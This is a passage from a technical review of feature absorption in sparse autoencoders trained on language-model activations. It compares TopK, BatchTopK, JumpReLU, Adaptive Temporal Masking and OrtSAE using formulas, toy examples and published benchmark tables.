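These correlations are strong, but they come from a second attempt. Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a different test, based on how often words in a family share the same strongest latent. Passing required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, and the result was +0.41. They traced the wrong sign to family size and then developed the new measure, with a different version for each of the two layers. They report this, and they fixed the measure before scoring the new families, which makes the second result more credible than an ordinary second attempt.

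A deeper problem is that HiPACE uses family size in place of k, because the number of children active at once could not be observed in real text. With family size held constant, the predicted boundary varies mainly with α², the amount by which the children differ from one another. The correlation may therefore show only that families of similar words have decoder directions more like the parent's, which could follow from the geometry of the activations without any trade-off between error and sparsity. HiPACE is interesting evidence on how SAEs store families of nouns, but it can't show whether a remedy that works for "starts with S" would keep a "fruit" latent firing on "apple".

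## Do TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU reduce absorption?

At the same L0, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs absorb less than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, but they still absorb. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on each input, BatchTopK keeps the same number on average across a batch, and JumpReLU switches off any latent that fires below a learned threshold. None of the three uses an L1 penalty, so the proof that absorption lowers the loss, which depends on that penalty, does not cover them. The three are hard to distinguish by how much they absorb, and changing L0 can affect absorption far more than switching between them.

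### How each function chooses latents

An L1 penalty grows with how strongly a latent fires, not only with whether it fires, so training makes all activations a little too small. This effect, called shrinkage, worsens reconstruction. Researchers developed TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU mainly to improve reconstruction at a given L0, not to prevent absorption. TopK dates from June 2024 and JumpReLU from July, before Chanin and colleagues described absorption that September.

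Write a = E(x − b) + c for the encoder's output before any selection. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest entries of a on each input and set the rest to zero:

z = TopK(a)

Their version leaves out the offset c. The main loss is just the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², since k already fixes the sparsity. They add a small term that trains dead latents, those that have stopped firing, to rebuild whatever the live ones missed. Up to 90% of the latents in their tests died without countermeasures. With this term and a better starting point for the encoder, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4.

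TopK activates k latents on every input, however much or little that input contains. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this. Given a batch of n inputs, they keep the n × k largest activations anywhere in the batch, so that one input can use more than k latents and another fewer. In their experiments, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, an SAE should give the same answer for an input whatever else is in the batch, so they replace the batch rule with one threshold for all latents:

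θ = the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches

The SAE then keeps every activation above θ. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this method, training all its SAEs with BatchTopK and switching to a threshold at inference.

JumpReLU has a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent and learns it during training. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it as

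zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

and minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

This is an L0 penalty. Each active latent costs λ, no matter how strongly it fires.

The thresholds are hard to train because a small change in θᵢ usually has no effect on a given input, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The change does affect the average loss over many inputs, because a few activations lie close enough to θᵢ to cross it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this effect from the inputs on which aᵢ falls within a narrow window around θᵢ. The threshold rises if these borderline activations reduce the squared error by less than λ each, and falls if they reduce it by more. The encoder and decoder weights get no gradient from the penalty, so training adjusts them only to improve reconstruction.

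All three papers compare their SAEs mainly on reconstruction at a given L0, which provides little evidence about absorption. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every input perfectly, by having a latent for each possible input, and still be useless for interpretation. Such an SAE would have no general latents. Absorption moves an SAE slightly in this direction, since it lets one latent represent what would otherwise take two. Better reconstruction at the same L0 could therefore even be a result of more absorption.

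### Why the incentive survives

The table shows what absorption saves under each rule on an input that contains a parent feature, its child and one unrelated feature, all at strength 1. In the SAE from the proof, the child's latent supplies a share δ of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ. The L0 penalty result applies when the thresholds are low enough for every latent to fire.

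| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 3λ | 2.5λ | 2λ |
| L0 penalty | 3λ | 3λ | 2λ |
| Squared error if only two latents may fire | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

As in the two-feature case, an L1 penalty falls with every increase in δ, while an L0 penalty falls only once the parent's latent is inactive. With JumpReLU, the latent can become inactive before δ reaches 1, as soon as its pre-activation drops below its threshold.

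TopK works differently because it fixes the number of active latents. Suppose k = 2 and three latents would be active without absorption. TopK drops one of them, so one feature is missing from the reconstruction and the squared error is 1. As soon as δ is above zero, the parent's latent is the weakest of the three, so TopK drops that one. The child's latent still supplies a share δ of the parent, which leaves a squared error of (1 − δ)². This error falls fastest at δ = 0, so TopK can reward partial absorption from the start through reconstruction error alone, even though it has no sparsity penalty.

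TopK gains from absorption only when an input has more features than k latents can represent. If the input contained just the parent and the child, two latents would be enough and TopK would gain nothing. BatchTopK could still gain, because turning off the parent's latent might let another input in the batch use one more. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference through Lagrange multipliers, which here set how much an extra active latent must reduce reconstruction error to be worth using. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. BatchTopK therefore behaves much like an L0 penalty with λ adjusted to keep the average number of active latents at k.

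In real language models, using a latent for one feature probably always means giving up something else it could represent. The BatchTopK SAE in the Matryoshka comparison left 28% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 40, so there was always more for a free latent to capture.

Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE in a toy world with twelve orthogonal features, and it learned the same absorbing pattern of encoder and decoder directions as the L1 SAEs in their four-feature world. They used more features because the SAE fails to learn the right ones when k is large relative to its width. Ten features occurred independently, each on 15% of inputs. The other two were a parent, which occurred on 40% of inputs, and its child, which occurred on 60% of those, or 24% of all inputs. Every feature had strength 1.

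The text gives k as 2 and the figure's caption gives it as 12. The caption is presumably a slip, since a budget of 12 would leave room for every feature at once. The value 2 also explains the result. An average input contains

10 × 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 features

so an SAE with one latent per feature would need slightly more than its budget. With full absorption, the parent and child together never use more than one latent, and the average falls to 1.90, which fits. A k of 3 would have removed this particular gain. The experiment shows that BatchTopK absorbs when its budget is a little too small, and it would be worth running again with a larger one, although an L0 above the true number of features causes other errors.

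### Does a threshold turn a weak parent into a silent one?

Gao and colleagues consider it an advantage that TopK sets small activations to zero. In their tests, simple explanations of latents, built from short token patterns, had more than 1.5 times as much recall with TopK as with ReLU, but slightly lower precision. They take this as a sign that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue similarly for JumpReLU, using a diagram in which the weak activations are false positives.

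But in partial absorption, a weak activation is correct. In the toy world where the parent's strength varied, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when parent and child both had strength 1.00, and at 0.12 when the parent had strength 0.90. Without the child, it fired at full strength. A threshold between 0.22 and 1.00 would keep the full-strength activations and remove both weak ones.

Whether training would put the threshold there depends on how strongly the parent's latent fires. If it fires at strength s and the SAE rebuilds the input perfectly, silencing it adds s² to the squared error and removes λ from the sparsity penalty. Silencing it therefore lowers the loss whenever s² is less than λ. The rule that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use to move thresholds reduces to the same comparison in this simple case.

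| Parent's latent fires at | Error from silencing it | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.048 | keep | keep | silence |
| 0.12 | 0.014 | keep | silence | silence |
| 1.00 (no child present) | 1.000 | keep | keep | keep |

Once the parent's latent is off, nothing supplies the rest of the parent's direction. Reconstruction training would then increase the parent's share in the child's decoder direction, which further reduces the benefit of turning the parent's latent back on. A threshold could therefore turn partial absorption into full absorption. Under TopK, the outcome depends on rank instead, so an activation of 0.22 survives only if fewer than k other latents have larger activations.

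All of this is inferred from the formulas. The activations of 0.22 and 0.12 come from a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, and none of the papers that introduced these functions repeats the experiment with a threshold. A JumpReLU SAE trained from scratch might never develop absorption, because partial absorption doesn't lower its penalty and only activations very close to a threshold change that threshold during training. But real features vary a good deal in strength, so some inputs with both parent and child would probably fall near the threshold early in training.

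Such a change would also affect the two metrics differently. If a threshold set a parent's latent to zero when it had been firing at 0.22, the token might count as a new case under the 2024 absorption rate, while SAEBench's absorption fraction for that token would rise only from 0.78 to 1.

### Absorption in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on language models

JumpReLU SAEs certainly absorb features, since the Gemma Scope SAEs, including the one with the "short" latent, are of this type. Most of what researchers know about absorption in language models is about JumpReLU SAEs.

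Chanin and colleagues trained TopK SAEs and SAEs with an L1 penalty on early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption in both. They wanted to show that absorption occurs whatever the architecture, not to rank the two. A ranking would be hard to interpret because the L0 of their Llama SAEs ranges from 27 to 110.

### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues ran a much broader comparison for SAEBench. They trained seven kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents). At each width, they aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens.

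The comparison covers ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, as well as two designs intermediate between an L1 and an L0 penalty. In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder sets which latents fire and another sets how strongly, with an L1 penalty on the first part. P-anneal starts training with an L1 penalty and gradually makes it closer to an L0 penalty, which counts active latents.

On Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, every other design has less absorption than ReLU, and the Matryoshka SAE has the least. P-anneal consistently has less absorption than Gated, but Karvonen and colleagues say that TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-anneal are otherwise often difficult to distinguish on their metrics. They plot absorption against L0 and do not say which of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU has the least.

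The order is quite different for reconstruction. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK is best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. P-anneal ranks below Gated here but beats it on absorption. A design that improves reconstruction therefore does not necessarily reduce absorption, or vice versa.

One likely reason ReLU does worst is that its L1 penalty rewards partial absorption, which SAEBench's metric counts. The gap between p-anneal and Gated fits this explanation, because Gated keeps its L1 penalty throughout training while p-anneal moves away from it. However, this is only one pair of designs, and they also differ in other ways.

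Shrinkage could also raise ReLU's absorption score without any extra absorption. SAEBench scores only tokens on which the main latents supply too little of the letter's direction. If an L1 penalty shrinks all activations by 10%, a main latent that would have supplied the right amount now supplies 90% of it, so SAEBench scores the token. Any small accidental contributions from unrelated latents then count as absorption. Nobody seems to have measured how much of ReLU's disadvantage comes from shrinkage.

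The result for ReLU also depends on details of training. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, the ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues then switched from the training method in *Towards Monosemanticity* to a later one from Anthropic, and the new ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They think the earlier ones scored well because so many of their latents were dead and couldn't absorb anything. The reversal is a good reason not to read much into small gaps between designs in papers that don't report how many latents are alive.

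In SAEBench, absorption grew with width in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. It also grew with width in the Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs, which extend to much larger widths. These range from about 16,000 to a million latents, at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A wider SAE has room for more child latents whichever of the three functions it uses. In SAEBench, however, all widths trained on the same number of tokens, so each latent in a wide SAE had fewer examples to learn from, which may explain some of the increase there.

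Karvonen and colleagues base their main conclusions on Gemma because the patterns on Pythia-160M were so different. The ranking of activation functions for absorption therefore comes mostly from one layer of one language model, with one concept family.

### Separating the activation function from L0

In Dvořák's measurements on Gemma Scope, raising L0 from 22 to 445 cut the absorption rate by a factor of about 13. Those SAEs all used JumpReLU, so a difference in activation function can't explain the drop.

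SAEBench's Matryoshka SAE chooses its active latents with BatchTopK but differs from a plain BatchTopK SAE in how the loss treats its nested blocks. In the paper that introduced this design, nesting cut the absorption rate by about 90% with the same activation function and L0. SAEBench found no comparable reduction from changing the activation function alone.

This makes sense if absorption depends mainly on the sparsity penalty for each active latent. A JumpReLU SAE has an explicit penalty, λ. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE has an implicit one, equal to the error that one more active latent would remove. Raising L0 lowers the penalty in all three, because the most useful latents are already active and the next one removes less error. If two SAEs have the same L0 and reconstruct about equally well, their penalties are probably similar, and so is the benefit of merging "starts with S" into "short".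 Changing the activation function changes how training sets the penalty, but not by enough to remove that benefit.

These designs can be hard to compare at the same L0. TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly, while the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE depends on λ and takes trial and error to control. Bussmann and colleagues criticise the original JumpReLU evaluation for choosing the SAEs closest to a desired L0, which meant comparing some whose L0 differed significantly. The mismatch may have only a modest effect on reconstruction, but absorption is very sensitive to L0, especially when L0 is low. Comparing whole curves across L0 values, as SAEBench does, largely avoids the problem.

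### Adaptive Temporal Masking

*Time-Aware Feature Selection* (Li and Ren, 2025) proposes Adaptive Temporal Masking (ATM), which selects latents based on both how strongly they fire and how useful they have been over the course of training. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU use only how strongly a latent fires on the current input or batch.

For each latent, ATM keeps two running averages that give recent batches more weight. One is of the latent's activation. The other is of the size of the reconstruction loss's gradient with respect to that activation, which indicates how much the latent matters for the error. The product of the two is the latent's importance, I. (Li and Ren also track how often each latent fires, but this doesn't enter the formula.) ATM then computes a threshold from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the importance scores,

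θ = μ + cσ

where c controls how strict the selection is. Latents above the threshold stay available. A latent below it is masked, meaning set to zero, with probability

p = 1 − exp(−r(θ − I)/θ)

where r is 0.5. Training starts with a warmup period without masking and later includes periodic pruning phases with a higher threshold. The loss is the squared error plus an ordinary L1 penalty on whatever the mask leaves.

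ATM's masking could reduce absorption by making the child's latent unreliable. Suppose the mask removes the child's latent with probability q and never removes the parent's. Whenever the child's latent is missing, an absorbing SAE also loses a share δ of the parent, which adds δ² to the squared error. Absorption then adds qδ² to the expected error, which could easily exceed the amount by which it lowers the L1 penalty. But if the mask removes the parent's latent just as often, it also favors absorption equally, because a child's latent that carries the parent can replace the parent's latent when that is missing. The two effects balance at δ = 0.5. By this reasoning, ATM protects a parent from absorption only if its importance measure ranks the parent's latent above the child's. This is plausible for a common feature such as "starts with S", whose latent has a higher average activation, but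 Li and Ren don't test it.

They trained their SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, and measured absorption with a projection metric stricter than SAEBench's current defaults. An absorbing latent had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and account for at least 40% of the letter's direction. ATM had the lowest absorption:

| | L0 | Absorption | Explained variance | Accuracy of a probe on one latent |
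|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 40 | 0.1402 | 0.60 | 0.770 |
| JumpReLU | 2,666 | 0.0114 | 0.73 | 0.715 |
| ATM | 3,280 | 0.0068 | 0.91 | 0.716 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 8,724 | 0.0161 | 0.98 | 0.638 |

Li and Ren describe this as a 40% reduction compared with the best existing method, JumpReLU. It is a 95% reduction compared with TopK. The difference from TopK is even larger for words that start with E, with 0.0069 for ATM and 0.3364 for TopK.

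These figures are almost impossible to interpret because L0 differs between the methods. ATM uses 82 times as many latents per input as TopK, and a far smaller increase in L0 was enough to cut absorption thirteenfold in Gemma Scope. ATM also uses 23% more latents per input than JumpReLU. In the same table, JumpReLU has about a twelfth of TopK's absorption, but the two scored almost the same in SAEBench at similar L0.

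An L0 of 3,280 is also larger than the activation vector's 2,304 entries. An SAE could rebuild any such vector exactly by using the same 2,304 directions every time, with no sparsity. By that standard, TopK is the only sparse SAE in the table. Its individual latents are also the best at detecting concepts, with an accuracy of 0.770 across 35 classification tasks. SAEBench's baseline for the same layer, a probe on raw entries of the activation vector, scores about 0.65, so ATM's accuracy is only slightly more than halfway from that baseline to TopK's.

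L0 can't explain every difference in the table. The ReLU SAE has by far the highest L0 but slightly more absorption than JumpReLU or ATM. Still, all three scores are below 0.02, and Li and Ren report no repeated runs, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

So many latents may have been active because training was too short for the JumpReLU thresholds to rise. Li and Ren trained on 5 million tokens, 1% of what SAEBench used, for about 2,400 steps, the first 1,000 of which were warmup. In SAEBench's own checkpoints, many metrics took about 50 million tokens to get most of the way to their final values. Li and Ren acknowledge that using a single graphics card limited their training data and choice of settings. The paper also gives two values, 0.9 and 0.99, for how slowly the running averages change, which anyone repeating the experiment would have to resolve.

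The next test is to train ATM to an L0 of 40 or 100 and compare it with BatchTopK, but the masking formula suggests this would be difficult. Even a latent with zero importance is masked with a probability of only 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%, and a stricter threshold can't raise this. The mask alone can therefore remove at most about 39% of the active latents on average. To get from 3,280 active latents down to 100, ATM would have to rely mostly on its L1 penalty, the part of the loss that rewards absorption.

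## Does an orthogonality penalty reduce absorption?

A penalty on similar decoder directions seems to reduce absorption, by a little over half in the clearest measurements, though a Matryoshka SAE reduces it much further. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) added such a penalty to a BatchTopK SAE. Absorption still lets the SAE use one fewer active latent, as it does under any of the activation functions, but the penalty now increases the loss when the absorbing latent's decoder direction overlaps with its parent's.

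### Why absorption makes decoder directions overlap

In the proof that absorption lowers the loss, the parent's decoder direction is f₁ and the child's is f₂ + δf₁. The cosine similarity between the two is

δ/√(1 + δ²)

which is 0 without absorption and 0.707 with full absorption. The last column of the table uses the TopK example from the previous section, in which the SAE has to drop the parent's latent and absorption makes up for some of the loss.

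| δ | Cosine with the parent | Squared cosine | Squared error that absorption removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.200 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

A penalty on the squared cosine is very small when absorption is slight. At δ = 0.1, the SAE gets 19% of the benefit of full absorption but incurs only 2% of the penalty. We should therefore expect a moderate penalty to reduce absorption rather than eliminate it.

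Decoder directions can also overlap for reasons other than absorption. One is feature composition, where a latent for "red square" overlaps with the latents for "red" and "square". *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports another, an unsuitable L0. In its toy BatchTopK SAEs, the average overlap between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0 and rose on either side. Reducing overlap therefore doesn't necessarily reduce absorption, so the two need to be measured separately.

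### How OrtSAE works

OrtSAE keeps the BatchTopK encoder and decoder and changes only the loss, which becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + α × (term for dead latents) + γ × (orthogonality penalty)

The general formula in the paper also has a sparsity penalty, but BatchTopK already fixes L0. Write dᵢ for the decoder direction of latent i. The orthogonality penalty is the average over all latents of

(the largest cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) for any other latent j)²

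The penalty therefore counts only each latent's overlap with its nearest neighbour. Directions that point away from each other add nothing to the penalty, because the formula uses the largest cosine rather than the largest absolute value.

Finding every nearest neighbour in an SAE with 65,536 latents would take about 4.3 billion comparisons per training step. Korznikov and colleagues instead shuffle the latents into random chunks of 8,192 at each step and look for neighbours only within a chunk, which cuts the number of comparisons to an eighth. An SAE twice as wide has twice as many chunks of the same size, so it needs twice as many comparisons, whereas comparing all pairs would take four times as many.

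A given parent and child are in the same chunk on about one step in eight, or roughly 30,000 times during training. The shuffling may also help by separating a child from latents that are closer to it than its parent is. If the latent for "short" is closer to one for "shorter" than to "starts with S", the penalty excludes its overlap with "starts with S" whenever all three are in the same chunk. But most chunks that contain "short" don't contain "shorter", so "starts with S" has a better chance of being the nearest neighbour.

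Korznikov and colleagues set γ to 0.25 and α to 1/32. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens and eight L0 values from 25 to 130. Their baselines were ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same width, trained on the same data in the same order. They repeated the comparison at an L0 of 70 on layer 20 of both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

### How far absorption falls

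Korznikov and colleagues plot absorption against L0 at layer 12 and find that OrtSAE has less absorption than BatchTopK across a wide range of L0 values, while the Matryoshka SAE has slightly less than OrtSAE. They quantify the difference between OrtSAE and BatchTopK only at an L0 of 70, where OrtSAE's absorption rate is 0.17 lower.

The OrtSAE paper's headline figure is a 65% reduction in absorption compared with "traditional SAEs". If that means BatchTopK, a drop of 0.17 implies that the rate fell from about 0.26 to 0.09. But when the number of chunks was varied at the same layer and L0, OrtSAE's rate was about 0.15 to 0.20. If OrtSAE's rate was 0.15, BatchTopK's would be 0.32 and the reduction would be 53%. The 65% might instead be relative to the ReLU SAE, which the paper also counts as traditional. This is a guess, but it would fit if the ReLU SAE's rate were about 0.43.

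The results for layer 20 are clearer because the paper gives them as numbers:

| Model | SAE | Absorption rate | Mean cosine with nearest neighbour | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.371 | 0.549 | 0.784 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.354 | 0.843 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.148 | 0.811 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReLU | 0.490 | 0.517 | 0.704 |
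| | BatchTopK | 0.148 | 0.327 | 0.769 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.022 | 0.149 | 0.722 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.762 |

OrtSAE has 57% less absorption than BatchTopK on Gemma and 53% less on Llama. The comparison is at the same L0, so the improvement doesn't come from letting more latents fire. Korznikov and colleagues report no repeated runs, but a drop this large on two language models is unlikely to be chance.

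But the Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption much more, by 93% on Gemma and 85% on Llama. OrtSAE's absorption is about six times as high as the Matryoshka SAE's on Gemma and three times as high on Llama, so the gap is small only at layer 12.

The Matryoshka SAE also has more decoder overlap than OrtSAE in both models, even though it has less absorption, so overlap is not a good guide to absorption here. One possible reason is that the nearest-neighbour average covers all 65,536 latents, most of which probably have nothing to do with first letters. Another is that nesting removes much of the benefit of absorption instead of adding a separate penalty.

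The experiment with chunks gives some evidence that the penalty itself causes the improvement. More chunks mean fewer comparisons and so a weaker penalty. Going from 4 chunks to 64 raised the mean nearest-neighbour cosine from about 0.10 to 0.20 and absorption from about 0.15 to 0.20, while explained variance stayed at 0.77 to 0.78. Varying γ would test this more directly, but the ablations cover only the number of chunks and how often training applies the penalty.

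### The other headline figures

Korznikov and colleagues report 15% less feature composition, 9% more distinct features and a 6% better score on Spurious Correlation Removal. The ICLR 2026 listing of *OrtSAE* gives the same figures.

Training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first gives a measure of composition. The second SAE has 16,384 latents, of which four are active on average. If it can reconstruct the directions well, those directions probably share parts. At layer 12 and an L0 of 70, the share of variance the second SAE explains is 0.06 lower for OrtSAE than for BatchTopK, and about the same as for the Matryoshka SAE. At layer 20, this share falls by 31% on both language models.

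The "9% more distinct features" means that 9% of OrtSAE's latents have no counterpart in the BatchTopK SAE with a cosine similarity of 0.2 or more. The corresponding figure for BatchTopK is 1.5%. This doesn't mean that OrtSAE found 9% more concepts. A dead latent with a random direction would also count as distinct, and the paper doesn't report how many latents are alive.

Both measures use only decoder directions, which the penalty directly pushes apart, so some improvement on them is almost automatic. They provide little evidence about whether the latents fire on the right words.

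Korznikov and colleagues looked for BatchTopK directions that could be rebuilt from a few OrtSAE directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95. One BatchTopK latent fires only on "Queen", and its direction is close to the sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royal concepts. Likewise, a latent for "jaw" splits into latents for "jaw", for the mouth in general and for the token "aw". We would hope to see splits like these if the penalty removed absorbed features from the more specific latents, but a few selected examples can't show how often this happens.

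The Spurious Correlation Removal score does use activations. At layer 20, OrtSAE scores 0.322 on Gemma, against 0.308 for BatchTopK and 0.385 for Matryoshka. On Llama, OrtSAE scores 0.151, BatchTopK 0.103 and Matryoshka 0.191. Matryoshka does best on both models, but in the audit, Chanin advises against relying on this score. The three designs are about equal on sparse probing and on automated ratings of how easy latents are to explain.

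OrtSAE's advantage over the Matryoshka SAE is in reconstruction. It explains 2.5 percentage points more variance on Gemma's layer 20 and 4 points more on Llama's, and is less than one point behind BatchTopK on both. The advantage is smaller when measured by the language model's prediction loss with the SAE's output in place of the original activations. At Gemma's layer 12 and an L0 of 40, the loss is 2.565 for OrtSAE and 2.579 for Matryoshka. At an L0 of 70 or more, the losses for OrtSAE, Matryoshka and BatchTopK are all within 0.001 of one another.

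OrtSAE's advantage over the Matryoshka SAE in training time is also small. BatchTopK took 325 minutes, OrtSAE with 8 chunks took 361, and the Matryoshka SAE took 373. The Matryoshka SAE therefore took 15% longer than BatchTopK, well below the 50% that Bussmann and colleagues reported. The OrtSAE time is for a modified version that applies the penalty only on every fifth step, at five times the weight. If the extra 36 minutes come from a fifth of the steps, applying the penalty on every step would add about 180 minutes and make OrtSAE slower than the Matryoshka SAE. The modified version performed about as well as the original, so there is little reason not to use it. With 64 chunks it took only 340 minutes, but that setting also had the most absorption.

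### Would the penalty catch "short"?

The latent that absorbed "starts with S" on the word "short" fired strongly, but its cosine with the first-letter probe was only 0.12. The squared cosine is 0.0144, about 1/35 of the 0.5 for full absorption in the toy example, where parent and child are equally strong.

More generally, if the child is r times as strong as the parent, a latent that fully absorbs the parent has a cosine of 1/√(1 + r²) with it:

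| Child's strength relative to the parent | Cosine | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.196 | 0.038 |
| 8.3 | 0.120 | 0.014 |

The benefit of absorption doesn't shrink in the same way, because full absorption removes the need for one active latent at any r. So the penalty is weakest for strong, specific concepts such as individual words, which are the usual absorbers in the first-letter task.

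A cosine of 0.12 wouldn't stand out in OrtSAE, where the average latent on Gemma's layer 20 has a cosine of 0.112 with its nearest neighbour. I'd expect that average to be about 0.09 for 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

 Pushing the overlap much below that level is hardly possible at this width.

However, the penalty compares only decoder directions, and the probe is not the main latent's decoder direction. The main latent's cosine with the probe is about 0.6. If the main and "short" latents overlap only along the probe's direction, their cosine is about 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.07, and the penalty is even smaller. If they also share something else, their cosine could be much higher. The Gemma Scope SAE also comes from a different layer and is a JumpReLU SAE with fewer latents, so the example shows how absorption could incur little penalty, not that it does so in OrtSAE.

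Absorption could also persist by spreading over several latents. Suppose the SAE has to supply one unit of the "starts with S" direction without the main latent, using latents that each fire at strength 2. A single latent needs a cosine of 0.5 with that direction, which gives a squared cosine of 0.25. Ten latents need a cosine of only 0.05 each, and their squared cosines add up to 0.025. Because the penalty uses squared cosines, spreading the same absorption over ten latents makes the penalty ten times smaller. OrtSAE may not penalize it at all, since a cosine of 0.05 is well below that of a typical nearest neighbour.

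The need to reconstruct activations accurately limits how widely absorption can spread across latents. A latent whose decoder direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction adds that part to the reconstruction whenever it fires, which causes errors unless it fires almost only on S-words. Latents for "short", "shorter" and "shortly" could therefore share the absorption, but a latent for adjectives would add errors on adjectives that start with other letters.

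SAEBench's absorption fraction would reveal such spreading, because by default it adds up the contributions of all latents outside the main set. Karvonen and colleagues designed it this way after finding that, in some SAEs, most cases involved several absorbing latents, a main latent that still fired weakly, or both. The SAEBench evaluation also produces a score for full absorption, which could miss the spreading, and Bhalla and colleagues report both scores. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, full absorption requires the main latents to be inactive and one other latent to supply at least 40% of the letter's direction, so ten latents supplying a tenth each would not count.

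Korznikov and colleagues used SAEBench but don't say which of the two scores their "absorption rate" is. They may have used the stricter one, because the Matryoshka SAE's values are very low and the default fraction also counts small accidental contributions. They mention tests on hierarchical concepts other than first letters but give no separate results for them.

Finally, the penalty could stop the child's latent from absorbing without making the parent's latent fire. The reconstruction of "short" would then lose the information that the word starts with S. The 2024 metric would no longer count the word as absorbed, because no other latent would supply the letter, but the "starts with S" latent would still miss it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *C²R* that OrtSAE works on the decoder, while absorption appears in which latents fire. Korznikov and colleagues don't report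 the recall of the first-letter latents, which would show whether they now fire on the words they used to miss.

### Do concepts have to be orthogonal?

The penalty applies to every strong similarity between decoder directions, but a language model may well use similar directions for related concepts. If the model represents "dog" and "wolf" with similar directions, forcing the corresponding decoder directions apart could make the SAE describe the model less accurately.

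An SAE's 65,536 latents can all be nearly orthogonal in 2,304 dimensions, so the main question is whether the model's own concepts are nearly orthogonal. The latents can't all be exactly orthogonal, and the Welch bounds set a minimum for their average overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives the general formula. For an SAE of this size, the minimum average squared cosine is about 0.0004, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.02.

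For parents and children, there is a good reply in the work of Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They argue that the vector for a parent concept is orthogonal to the *difference* between the child's vector and the parent's. Write v for "animal" and c for "dog". Then

v·(c − v) = 0

The vectors v and c are not themselves orthogonal, because v·c = v·v. But an SAE doesn't need a latent for the whole of c. It can use v for the "animal" latent and c − v for the "dog" latent, and fire both on "dog":

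v + (c − v) = c

These two decoder directions are orthogonal, so they incur no penalty. An absorbing SAE would use c for its "dog" latent, and would incur a penalty because c overlaps with v. The penalty therefore favours the solution without absorption, even though "dog" and "animal" are related.

This argument has two limits. Park and colleagues measure angles with a modified inner product, derived from how the model produces its output, and tested their claim on nouns from WordNet. OrtSAE uses ordinary cosines on activations from the middle of the model, where the same directions may not be orthogonal. The argument also covers only a parent and its child. "Dog" and "wolf" may differ from other animals in very similar ways. Another latent for "canine" could represent what they share, but then "dog" would need three active latents, which sparse training discourages.

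OrtSAE's small loss of reconstruction quality is mildly reassuring. On Gemma's layer 20, the mean nearest-neighbour cosine fell from 0.354 to 0.112, while explained variance fell by only 0.007. We might expect a larger drop in explained variance if the penalty had forced apart many directions that are close together in the model. But an SAE this wide can reconstruct activations well from many different sets of directions, so good reconstruction doesn't prove that it learned the right ones.

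### Penalising every overlap

Miller and colleagues penalise the overlap between all pairs of decoder directions, whereas OrtSAE penalises only the overlap between nearest neighbours. Their penalty is the sum of the squared inner products, so it also acts on weak overlaps and on directions that point away from each other. It would apply to the overlap between a latent like the one for "short" and its parent even if the latent had closer neighbours. Because the inner products are squared, though, spreading absorption over many latents still gives a smaller penalty than concentrating it in a few.

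The penalty covers only 1,024 randomly drawn latents at each step, to limit computation. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, it therefore compares a given parent and child only about once in 4,100 steps, versus once in eight for OrtSAE.

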